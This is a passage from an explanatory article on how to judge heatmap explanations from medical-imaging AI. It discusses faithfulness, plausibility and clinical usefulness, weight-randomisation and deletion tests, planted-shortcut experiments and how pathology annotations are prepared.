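# Measuring the clinical usefulness of AI explanations against annotated pathology in medical images

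## Heatmaps, pathology annotations and the three questions about an explanation

AI models that read medical images usually return a finding and a probability, such as "pneumonia, 82%". The number alone gives a doctor little to check, so developers often add an explanation. This is most often a heatmap (also called a saliency map), an overlay that gives each pixel a value for its influence on the model's prediction. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) describes a set of 221 papers on medical explanations, most of which use visual methods of this kind. To judge a heatmap, researchers commonly ask experts to mark the disease on the same image with a box, an outline or a point, and then compute how closely the heatmap matches the mark. The experts' mark is the reference annotation, and any number that measures the match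 is an overlap score.

Pneumothorax is air in the space between the lung and the chest wall, and it can be fatal. According to *Searching for pneumothorax in x-ray images using autoencoded deep features*, the American College of Radiology lists it among the findings that radiologists should report to clinicians within minutes. Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a high score for pneumothorax, and the heatmap highlights the upper part of one lung. A radiologist who has not seen the heatmap has outlined the air. Even if the highlighted area matches the outline, the overlap alone does not show that the model detected the air or that the heatmap will help the next doctor.

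### Why a classifier needs a heatmap at all

Most models of this kind are classifiers. A classifier learns from whole images with labels attached, and it outputs a score for each finding but not its location. CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray classifier, learned from 112,120 films, of which 2,793 were labelled "pneumothorax". Software extracted those labels from the written radiology reports, and nobody marked where the air was. Training rewards such a model for using any feature that separates the labelled films from the rest, wherever it appears on the film.

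A localisation model also learns from boxes or outlines. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) built one in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*. Their annotators marked points along the edge of the collapsed lung and the chest wall, then joined them into a polygon around the air. Medical students drew some of the outlines, and expert radiologists verified every outline used for training. One component predicts where the lung has come away from the wall, and a second converts this into a probability of pneumothorax for the whole film. The user gets the probability and a box around the affected region.

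Rueckel and colleagues compared the models by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased film above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing). The final localisation model reached 0.877 for one-sided pneumothorax, compared with at most 0.778 for established algorithms trained on public data without outlines. The improvement can't all be attributed to the outlines, because its training films also came from more clinics, and a small share came from the hospital that supplied the test films.

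Outlining disease on medical images is slow and expensive. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls heatmaps particularly useful in medicine, because they provide a location from a model trained without any. But that location is reconstructed after training, and nothing in the classifier's training corrected it, whereas a localisation model's training directly corrects the boxes it predicts. Saporta and colleagues point out that when a heatmap misses the disease, it is hard to know whether the error comes from the model or the heatmap method.

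### The three families of heatmap method

In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) tested 16 activation-based, gradient-based and perturbation-based explanation methods on a model that grades brain tumours from MRI.

Their activation-based method was Grad-CAM. The last convolutional layer of an image network holds a stack of small grids, each recording where on the image some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the pneumothorax score would respond to a change in each grid, uses that as the grid's weight, adds the weighted grids together and discards negative values:

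$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $A^k$ is the $k$-th grid and $\alpha_k$ is the gradient of the score with respect to that grid, averaged over its cells. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, calls the output a "coarse localization map". DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, ends in a grid of 7 by 7 cells when its input is 224 pixels wide. On a film 35 centimetres across, each cell is about 5 centimetres wide. In the test set of Rueckel and colleagues, 40% of the one-sided pneumothoraces measured less than 1 centimetre at their widest. A Grad-CAM map centred on such a rim of air would still extend far beyond its edges.

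Gradient-based methods follow the gradient back to the individual pixels and record how quickly the score changes when each one changes. Their maps are much finer but noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps from many slightly altered copies of the image. Once a model is confident, its score may hardly respond to any single pixel, so Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral image, such as an all-black one, to the real image.

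Perturbation-based methods change the image and record how the model's score changes, without using the model's internals. Occlusion slides a patch across the image and highlights the places where covering it lowers the score most. LIME divides the image into regions, hides many different subsets of them, and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. SHAP uses a method from game theory to credit each region with its average contribution over combinations of the others. These methods take time. On three-dimensional brain scans, Jin and colleagues needed over 16 minutes for an occlusion map, compared with 1.8 seconds for a plain gradient map and 0.6 seconds for a Grad-CAM map.

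The boundaries between the families aren't fixed. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, classify Grad-CAM as a gradient-based method because its weights are gradients. It was the most used method in the 51 studies they reviewed. Methods can also disagree about the same film. For one chest X-ray network, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. The Grad-CAM and SHAP values had correlations of 0.66 to 0.79, depending on the hospital, while the LIME values correlated only weakly with both.

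### Faithful, plausible, useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. Jin and colleagues argue that neither human judgement nor expert annotation can measure faithfulness, since people don't know what goes on inside the model. An explanation is plausible if it agrees with what human experts expect. It is clinically useful if clinicians make better decisions with it than with the AI prediction alone. If a study instead compares doctors who have a prediction and a heatmap with doctors who have neither, the heatmap's measured benefit will include any benefit from the prediction. Asking doctors whether a heatmap seems useful measures perceived utility, which Ud Din and colleagues keep separate from diagnostic accuracy.

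Pneumothorax shows how one of these properties can hold without another, because it has a notorious shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a sign of the disease. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, so many films labelled "pneumothorax" show a drain. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist reviewing the errors of a DenseNet-121 classifier noticed that the pneumothoraces it missed often had no drain. The test AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Drains appeared in 80% of the positive films. The model was therefore weaker on untreated patients, the ones in danger. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026)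 reports that Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found the same pattern in a second public dataset. Training on outlines helps but doesn't remove the problem. Rueckel and colleagues' final model still scored 0.892 with a drain and 0.831 without.

Now take a film with both air and a drain, far enough apart for a heatmap to separate them.

| What the model's score rests on | Where the heatmap is brightest | Faithful? | Plausible? |
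| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The air | The air | Yes | Yes |
| The drain | The drain | Yes | No |
| The drain | The air | No | Yes |
| The air | The drain | No | No |

A doctor sees only the second column of the table. A bright patch over the air could come from a sound model and a sound heatmap method, or from a model that relies on the drain and a method that wrongly highlights the air. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) presents the same four combinations of sound and flawed model and method, and shows that judging by looks leads to the right conclusion only when both are sound. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes the plausible but unfaithful map as arguably the most worrying, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking. These cases are harder to separate on real films than in the table.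 A drain ends in the space where the air collects, so a coarse map of the drain may cover much of the outlined air and get a decent overlap score, even though it faithfully shows that the model relies on a shortcut.

The table has no column for clinical usefulness because the other entries don't determine it. Every entry in the first row is favorable, but a radiologist who had already seen a large pneumothorax gains nothing from the map. The same kind of map could change the report if it marked a thin rim of air at the top of the lung that a tired reader might miss. The implausible map in the second row may be the most useful of the four if it leads the doctor to notice that the model's score comes from the tube and to discount that score. If the model mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, a bright patch on the fold might persuade a doctor who would otherwise have dismissed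 the finding.

Of the three properties, overlap with a reference annotation directly addresses plausibility. It compares the heatmap with what an expert marked, and neither the model's internal computation nor the doctor's decision enters into the calculation. (Researchers can build artificial images in which they know what the model must have used, and then overlap does bear on faithfulness. An outline of real disease carries no such guarantee.)

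### Who wants the measurement

Developers want a numerical score for explanation methods because they have many to choose from and would otherwise pick by eye. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) write that quantitative evaluation can be used to validate a single method, compare several on equal terms, and make explanation quality a training goal.

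Hospitals also worry that a model may do worse on their patients and machines than it did where its developers trained it. Vendors can offer the heatmap as a safeguard, reasoning that a doctor will notice when the bright patch is in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with two classifiers trained on films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and applied to films from Stanford and Hanoi. On the Stanford films that radiologists had also marked, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for at most 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. On NIH films with a boxed pneumothorax, one model's brightest point never fell inside the box. The researchers also checked whether predictions were more likely to be correct when the map concentrated on the chest. Adding that information to the model's confidence improved error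 detection negligibly at best, and made it worse at one hospital. Concentration on the chest is a looser test than overlap with the disease, but a hospital could run it without paying anyone to draw outlines.

Clinicians want to know whether to believe the prediction in front of them. Jin and colleagues asked six neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, when they would look at a heatmap. Five chose "when I doubt about the prediction from AI", and five chose verifying the AI's decisions. The researchers also observed that the doctors tended to assume the heatmap was completely faithful, and so accepted or rejected the prediction according to how plausible the map looked. Six participants are too few to measure how common this is. If it is widespread, doctors are deciding whether to believe the model based on plausibility, which is not a valid test of that.

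### How often researchers test explanations with physicians

By 2022, researchers had not often tested AI explanations of medical images with physicians. Jin and colleagues counted 102 works that proposed or applied explanation methods for medical images. Of these, 35% evaluated the explanations with computational metrics only, 8% did so through a study with physicians, and 5% used both. At most 13% had therefore tested their explanations with physicians, and more than half reported neither kind of evaluation.

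Newer counts are higher. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found that 193 of them (52%) validated the explanation in some way. Experts or users provided the validation in 104 studies, another 74 mixed several methods, and ten relied on quantitative metrics. These figures don't show that practice has improved since the count of 102 works, because the review covers only cancer, leaves out papers that mention explanations in passing, and accepts anything from an interview to a usability test as expert validation.

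Ud Din and colleagues used a stricter condition, including only studies in which clinicians took part in evaluating the explanations. They found 51 such studies across medical imaging up to November 2025, 23 of them published that year. The studies were small, with a median of ten clinicians. Thirty-four explicitly measured the effect on clinical decisions, but only six set out to test whether explanations make doctors more or less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

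## Testing whether a heatmap reflects the model

It makes sense to check that a heatmap reflects the model before comparing it with an outline of disease. Doctors tend to assume that it does, as Jin and colleagues observed with the neurosurgeons in their study. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) warns that heatmaps can raise users' confidence even when they don't match the model's decision process.

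Some clinicians are harder to convince. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed heatmaps from a model that diagnoses a muscle disease. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. They, too, judged the model by how its heatmaps looked, complaining of "very broad and generic" highlights and of highlights in the wrong place.

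Comparing a heatmap with an expert's outline doesn't show whether the heatmap reflects the model. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) demonstrated this with a linear model trained to recognise handwritten digits. Such a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products, so the products show exactly how much each pixel contributes to the score. Wang and Wang drew a box around each digit and found a hit rate of 100%, where the hit rate is the share of cases in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the reference annotation. They then changed the weights of the top-left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every digit's score. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the model gave the same answers as before, with the same accuracy of 79.51%. The hit rate fell to 0%, although the explanation was exact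 both times. One could fairly object that this pixel never affects which digit the model chooses, but the hit rate doesn't measure that.

A test of faithfulness therefore has to change the model, the image or the training data and check whether the heatmap responds as it should.

### Weight randomisation

What a network has learned is stored in its weights. If random numbers replace them, the network no longer knows anything about disease, and a map that explained the trained network should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

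1. Produce a heatmap for an image with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random values, and produce the map again for the same image.
3. Randomise the next layer as well, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

A common measure for the last step is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images in small windows:

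$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two images, and the constants prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Adebayo and colleagues also used rank correlation, which measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance.

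"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether heatmaps change when a model's weights are randomized, and concluded that plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM pass. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same even when every weight was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp boundaries in an image without using a model. The edge of a collapsed lung is also a sharp boundary, so such a map could overlap an outlined pneumothorax without any connection to the classifier.

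The result of a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs of the values, though, the correlation stayed high, and the shape of the bird in the test photograph was still visible because Integrated Gradients multiplies its gradients by the image. Grad-CAM's SSIM stayed as high as that of Guided Backpropagation, even though the researchers counted Grad-CAM as a pass. A study that reported SSIM alone might therefore have failed the most widely used method in medical imaging. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) cites work by Yona and Greenfeld showing that the results also depend on the distribution of the images, so the test can't be the only basis for comparing methods. On chest films, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for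 Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) included randomisation among several criteria, and all eight methods failed at least one of them.

A heatmap can change under randomisation and still be wrong. If a perfectly faithful heatmap were turned upside down, it would depend on the weights exactly as much as the original and pass the test just as easily, but it would point to the wrong end of the lung. The test is still defensible as long as nobody treats a pass as proof. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes it as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. The test therefore gives a reason to reject Guided Backpropagation, which fails it, but Grad-CAM's pass is not enough reason to trust its maps.

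For some networks, Grad-CAM is almost certain to pass the first step. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in DenseNet-121, the weight Grad-CAM gives each grid is the classification layer's weight divided by the number of cells. Randomising that layer is therefore bound to change the map, and in their experiment it reduced the average rank correlation with the original to 0.03. It also follows that the map's values, before Grad-CAM discards the negative ones, add up to the model's score apart from a constant. The map shows how the evidence in the final grids is distributed, but it doesn't provide an independent check on the score. The map's concentration on the chest also did little to expose errors, because confident false positives, like true positives, rest on strong evidence that usually lies in the chest.

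### Deletion

Deletion tests the map against the model's behaviour on a particular image. Suppose a model gives a film a 0.90 probability of pneumothorax. The tester blacks out the 10% of pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and runs the model again, and the probability falls to 0.40. Blacking out a random 10% lowers it only to 0.85. The highlighted pixels evidently mattered more to this prediction than pixels in general. Testers usually repeat the removal for larger and larger shares of the image, plot the probability against the share removed, and compute the area under the curve:

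$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^1 f(p)\,dp$$

Here $f(p)$ is the model's probability after a share $p$ of the pixels is removed. A smaller area means the probability falls faster, so the heatmap is better.

The probability may fall only because a film with black holes in it looks unlike anything the model saw in training. Wang and Wang tested VGG-16, a photograph classifier, and found that its scores at first fell faster when they removed random pixels than when they removed the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken literally, this would mean that random pixels explain the model better than Grad-CAM does. But random removal leaves thousands of isolated dots across the picture, whereas removing Grad-CAM's top pixels leaves a solid patch. To separate the effects of location and scatter, they removed scattered pixels within a region Grad-CAM had highlighted. Scores fell further than with either method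 alone, so both location and scatter contributed. A fairer control for the pneumothorax film would remove randomly placed patches of the same size and shape as the highlighted area.

Some researchers retrain the model on images with the pixels already missing, so that images with gaps resemble its training data. This requires a new model for each share of pixels removed, and the heatmap explains the original model rather than the new ones. Others fill the gaps with realistic content. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, did this for histopathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. They trained an image generator only on normal lymph-node tissue. For each tumour image, they divided the heatmap into five levels of brightness and replaced the areas at the top four levels with generated normal tissue, starting with the brightest. After each replacement, they ran the classifier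 again and recorded the probability of a tumour.

The inpainted images stayed closer to the originals. Replacing the brightest area by inpainting gave a perceived difference of 0.038, compared with 0.070 for blurring and 0.111 for black pixels. Afshar and colleagues then used each kind of deletion to rank seven heatmap methods on 100 tumour images. Inpainting ranked five of the seven methods in the same position as their reference ranking did, compared with three for the best alternative.

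That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The reference ranking came from intersection over union (IoU) between the heatmaps and the experts' tumour outlines, so the researchers validated a test of faithfulness by its agreement with a measure of plausibility. This works only if the classifier relies on the outlined tumour, which its 98.6% accuracy makes believable but doesn't prove. Five of the seven methods also had IoU values between 0.644 and 0.648, so their order may be little more than chance. Every kind of deletion, including black pixels, matched the clear differences by ranking Full-Grad first and Eigen-CAM last. The main argument for inpainting is therefore that it produces more natural images.

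Researchers can also use deletion on a model without involving a heatmap. A brain tumour scan usually combines several MRI sequences, each showing different tissue properties. Kumar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation*, blanked out one sequence at a time and measured how much worse the model outlined the tumour. For one network, removing the contrast-enhanced sequence lowered the Dice score for the tumour core by 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the expert. A heatmap that gave this sequence little importance would be hard to reconcile with that result. (A blank sequence is unnatural too, so the size of the drop needs the same caution.)

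### Planted evidence

With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer against which to check the heatmap. Researchers can create a case in which they do:

1. Add a known feature, such as a hospital tag, to the training images that carry one particular label, and train a model on them.
2. Add the feature to new images that lack it, and confirm that the model's predictions change.
3. Produce heatmaps for images with the feature, and measure how strongly they highlight it.
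4. Do the same with a model that ignores the feature. Its heatmaps should not highlight it.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a simple non-medical example. A white square of 5 by 5 pixels appears in the corner of every training picture of a car, and the model learns to treat it as a sign of a car. On test pictures with the square, the brightest point of the heatmap falls inside it 96% of the time for a gradient map and 100% of the time for Grad-CAM. The square is such an obvious feature that a heatmap method should at least be able to find it.

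Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran the full procedure on hand and knee X-rays. In the hand images, which the model sorted by bone age, they added a hospital tag to the films of children before puberty. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm reliance, they took images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the feature, and computed the probability that the prediction switched to the planted class $j$:

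$$P\big[f(x+\text{feature})=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big]$$

The researchers considered a model to rely on the feature if this value exceeded 0.85, and to be normal if it stayed below 0.1 for every class and feature. They then used SSIM to compare each heatmap with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. As a rule of thumb, they treated SSIM scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

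| Heatmap method | Hand: model relies on tag | Hand: model ignores tag | Knee: model relies on tag | Knee: model ignores tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

The columns for models that ignore the tag matter because they show false alarms. On knee images, SmoothGrad's maps looked almost equally like those expected from a model that uses the tag, whether or not the model used it. Guided Backpropagation was best at highlighting a tag the model relied on, but it also gave the strongest false alarms. It had failed the weight randomisation test four years earlier. A tag has sharp edges, so a method that behaves like an edge detector will highlight it under any model. Without a normal model for comparison,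 Guided Backpropagation would have ranked first in the planted-tag test.

In practice, a developer may not know which shortcut to look for and may have no images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues imitated this by comparing the two models' heatmaps on films without the tag. For three of the methods, the similarity on hand films was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. But a developer has only one model's maps, and nothing in a slightly different map of a hand suggests a hospital tag that is missing from the film. In an accompanying study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps did not clearly reject the model that relied on a shortcut, even after the researchers had told them that shortcuts were possible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanations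 may be effective for finding unknown shortcuts.

Results on chest X-rays were more encouraging for some methods. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on films from CheXpert, a public dataset from Stanford. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting obstruction to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training films and left the negative ones unchanged. The test films had the same artefacts in the same proportions. As the proportion rose, the area under the ROC curve approached a perfect 1, so by this usual measure the models seemed to improve as they relied more on the artefact.

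Sun and colleagues scored a heatmap by the share of the altered pixels that fell among its top 10%:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac{|\text{altered pixels}\cap\text{top }10\%|}{|\text{altered pixels}|}$$

Sun and colleagues counted only films on which adding the artefact reversed the prediction, which confirmed that the model relied on the artefact in each one. They also checked whether the heatmap changed when the artefact appeared. Of the five methods they applied to a standard network, SHAP did best. It was very good at finding tags but struggled with the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one of the regions that SHAP scores as a unit. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation performed poorly, and Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training films had contained the artefact. Attri-Net, a classifier whose prediction is a simple calculation on its own maps,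 gave the most balanced results. Adebayo and colleagues had tested neither SHAP nor Attri-Net on their X-rays, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Sun and colleagues also knew where to look, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a developer without that knowledge would notice the problem.

A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), added the text "CXR-ROOM1" to X-rays showing enlarged hearts. The text was readable in the model's overall explanation for that condition. It also appeared faintly in the explanation for oedema (fluid in the lungs), although the study had not tagged X-rays for oedema. The two conditions often occur together, so the tag had become a weak clue to both.

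The main objection to planted evidence is that a tag is much simpler than disease. It has sharp edges and a fixed position, whereas a small pneumothorax may be visible only as a faint line. Researchers can make the planted feature harder to find, as *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) did with squares that move from image to image and subtle noise of the kind a scanner might add. But heatmaps themselves have trouble with harder features. When Adebayo and colleagues blurred the background, every method struggled to reveal that the model relied on it. Real shortcuts may be at least as diffuse. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) gives the example of a COVID-19 model that might infer that a patient is elderly and therefore more likely to have the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space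 via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that models can predict race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it. No single spot on a film shows a patient's age or race, so a heatmap has no correct place to highlight. Finding a tag is therefore only modest evidence that a method works, but failing to find one that the model demonstrably uses is strong evidence that it doesn't.

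### A scorecard for medical devices

Developers have no agreed way to report tests like these. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, proposed a scorecard. It describes the explanation method, its intended users and its known failures, and is used to grade the method on four criteria: consistency, plausibility, fidelity (or faithfulness) and usefulness. An explanation is consistent if it stays similar when the image changes slightly, such as by added noise or rotation. Usefulness can include helping users do the task faster as well as better.

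Lago and colleagues applied every criterion except usefulness to heatmaps for 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because software had generated the images, the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM on a lesion detector. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network in turn and records how far the score falls. Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the network's internal grids, without using the score for any finding.

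The maps from both Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM varied noticeably with the X-ray dose and with rotation, even where the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's maps matched the true lesion locations much better. To measure fidelity, Lago and colleagues randomised layers of the model and, separately, covered the part of the image where the map was brightest. Ablation CAM did better here too. Covering its brightest region reduced the model's accuracy, while covering Eigen CAM's had little effect, as one would expect given that Eigen CAM doesn't use the model's score.

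One of their examples is less convincing. When they covered the region that was brightest in the heatmap, the prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a great deal, and they read this as a sign of high fidelity. By the logic of deletion, this result suggests low fidelity, since the prediction evidently didn't depend on the region ranked highest in the heatmap.

The scorecard has no pass marks, because different devices may need different ones, but it does specify an order for the checks. Lago and colleagues would test consistency first, then plausibility, then fidelity, and ask doctors to judge usefulness only for explanations that pass all three. This saves the doctors' time, but it puts agreement with experts before agreement with the model. That order is hard to reconcile with their own warning that an implausible map can still correctly expose a flawed classifier. If a pneumothorax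 classifier relied on chest drains, an accurate heatmap would highlight the drain, fail on plausibility, and be excluded before anyone had tested its fidelity.

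## Preparing the reference annotations

Lago and colleagues could check plausibility exactly, because software had placed every lesion in their mammograms. In images of real patients, experts have to mark the disease. Researchers must first decide which experts to use, what they should mark and what they may know about the patient. Each decision can change the score of the same heatmap.

### Presence, location and reasons

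Researchers use "ground truth" for three easily confused kinds of fact. With a pneumothorax, it can mean that the patient has one, which a CT scan can confirm even if the X-ray looks normal. It can mean where the air is visible on the X-ray. It can also mean the features that justify the diagnosis, typically a thin white line at the edge of the lung with no blood vessels beyond it. An outline of the air supplies only the location. Whoever draws it already believes the disease is present, and the outline doesn't show whether they recognised the air by the line, the missing vessels or both.

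Some datasets mark the location of some abnormalities but record only the presence of others. Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2022) published *VinDr-CXR*, a dataset of 18,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam. Radiologists drew boxes around 22 kinds of finding, such as nodules and pneumothoraces, but assigned diagnoses such as pneumonia and tuberculosis to the whole image. Saporta and colleagues left pneumonia out of their outlining study because it is a clinical rather than a radiological diagnosis. A radiologist can outline a shadow in the lung, but doctors also need the patient's symptoms and blood tests to decide whether it is an infection.

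A model can also use a relevant feature to detect pathology and still highlight areas outside the annotation. In *From slides (through tiles) to pixels*, Bertolini, Le and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect necrosis (dead tissue) in rat livers, using only one label per microscope slide. On average, 40–50% of the area highlighted in their heatmaps lay inside the pathologists' outlines of dead tissue, even when they kept only the brightest 5% of pixels. The bright areas tended to follow the border between healthy and dead tissue. Looking for that border is a sensible way to detect necrosis, but it halves the score because a band along the border lies about half inside the outline.

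The pathologists had outlined only part of the dead tissue, which could also have lowered the figure. Bertolini and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with outlines that a second model drew across the whole slide, and the share inside the outlines rose only to about 55%. Their evidence that the classifier relies on the border still comes mainly from the heatmaps.

### What to mark

A point is the quickest annotation to make, a box takes two clicks, and an outline takes many more. A point is enough to check whether a heatmap covers the right spot, but it has no area, so it can't be used to compute overlap.

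The difference between a box and an outline is largest for thin, curved lesions. Suppose a rim of air 1 centimetre wide curves around the top of a lung in a quarter circle with an outer radius of 10 centimetres. The air covers about 15 square centimetres. The smallest box around it measures 10 by 10 centimetres, so about 85% of the box is something else, mostly lung. The table compares a heatmap that highlights exactly the air with one that highlights only the lung inside the curve. IoU is the area two regions share, divided by the total area they cover.

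| Highlighted area | IoU with outline | IoU with box | Brightest point in outline? | Brightest point in box? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the air | 1.00 | 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| Only the lung inside the curve | 0.00 | 0.64 | No | Yes |

Measured against the box, the heatmap that misses the air completely has four times the IoU of the perfect one and the same hit rate.

In a CT or MRI scan, annotators can outline a lesion on one slice or on every slice. If a spherical highlighted region has the same centre as a spherical lesion but a diameter 50% larger, the IoU is $(1/1.5)^2 = 0.44$ on the middle slice and $(1/1.5)^3 = 0.30$ over the whole volume. Scores from single slices are therefore not comparable with scores from volumes.

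How carefully to draw the border depends on what the outline is for. *Handling Inter-Annotator Agreement for Automated Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2019) notes that the exact limits of a skin lesion don't matter for some uses, but describing its border requires tracing every irregularity. *Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two hospitals that outline brain lesions in multiple sclerosis. One wants to count the lesions and draws many small outlines, while the other wants to measure their volume and draws fewer, larger ones. Both sets of outlines are valid for their purpose, but a coarse heatmap that spreads across several neighbouring lesions will match the larger outlines better.

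### Who marks the disease, and what they know

Individual annotators have habits. *Impact of individual rater style on deep learning uncertainty* (2021) describes a reader's style with two numbers, both based on how far the size of the reader's outline differs from that of the consensus:

$$\mathrm{bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-c_i),\qquad \mathrm{spread}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i-c_i-\mathrm{bias})^2}$$

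Here $r_i$ is the number of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the reader marked in image $i$, $c_i$ is the number in the consensus, and $N$ is the number of images. A reader with a positive bias tends to draw larger outlines than the consensus, and a reader with a small spread is consistent from image to image. Larger outlines favour coarse methods such as Grad-CAM.

Equipment also affects the outlines. Nichyporuk and colleagues point out that a lesion can look slightly larger or smaller depending on the contrast of the display. If annotators correct an outline drawn by software, the result also depends on the software and on how much they change. Under *RIDGE* (2024), a checklist for medical image segmentation studies, researchers should report the annotation software, any automatic first draft, their instructions to annotators and how they resolved disagreements.

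The instructions given to readers determine what they can disagree about. Saporta and colleagues told their radiologists which findings were present, so the readers only had to locate them. In *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), five chest radiologists had to find the abnormalities themselves. They drew ellipses and rated their certainty in each, from "unlikely" (under 10%) to "consistent with" (over 90%). After a first round, they discussed their differences and received written definitions. The average IoU between pairs of readers then rose from 0.25 to 0.36 for fluid in the lungs, but stayed at 0.75 for an enlarged heart. The second round used different films, only 11 of which counted towards the figure for fluid, so the improvement may be partly due to chance.

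Annotators may also have information that is not in the image. The radiologists who annotated VinDr-CXR received no clinical information, and those who annotated REFLACX saw no earlier films or side views either. Withholding this information seems fair to a model that gets only one image, but it may make the annotations less reliable. Nichyporuk and colleagues cite a study by Freeman and others in which annotators without the medical history sometimes produced outlines that were potentially "unacceptable" compared with those of readers who had the full records. A heatmap could score lower for highlighting real disease that the annotator missed.

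Giving annotators extra information carries the opposite risk, that they outline disease nobody can see on the image given to the model. *TriALS* (2026) describes a dataset of liver lesions on CT scans taken with and without contrast dye, which makes many lesions stand out. Software copied each outline from the scan where the lesion was clearest to the scan without dye, and annotators then reviewed the result. Such an outline may record the disease more accurately, but it can be an unfair target for a heatmap if part of the lesion isn't visible without dye. Similarly, a biopsy can prove that the sampled tissue is cancerous, but it doesn't show how much of the cancer is visible on the scan.

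### Combining several readers

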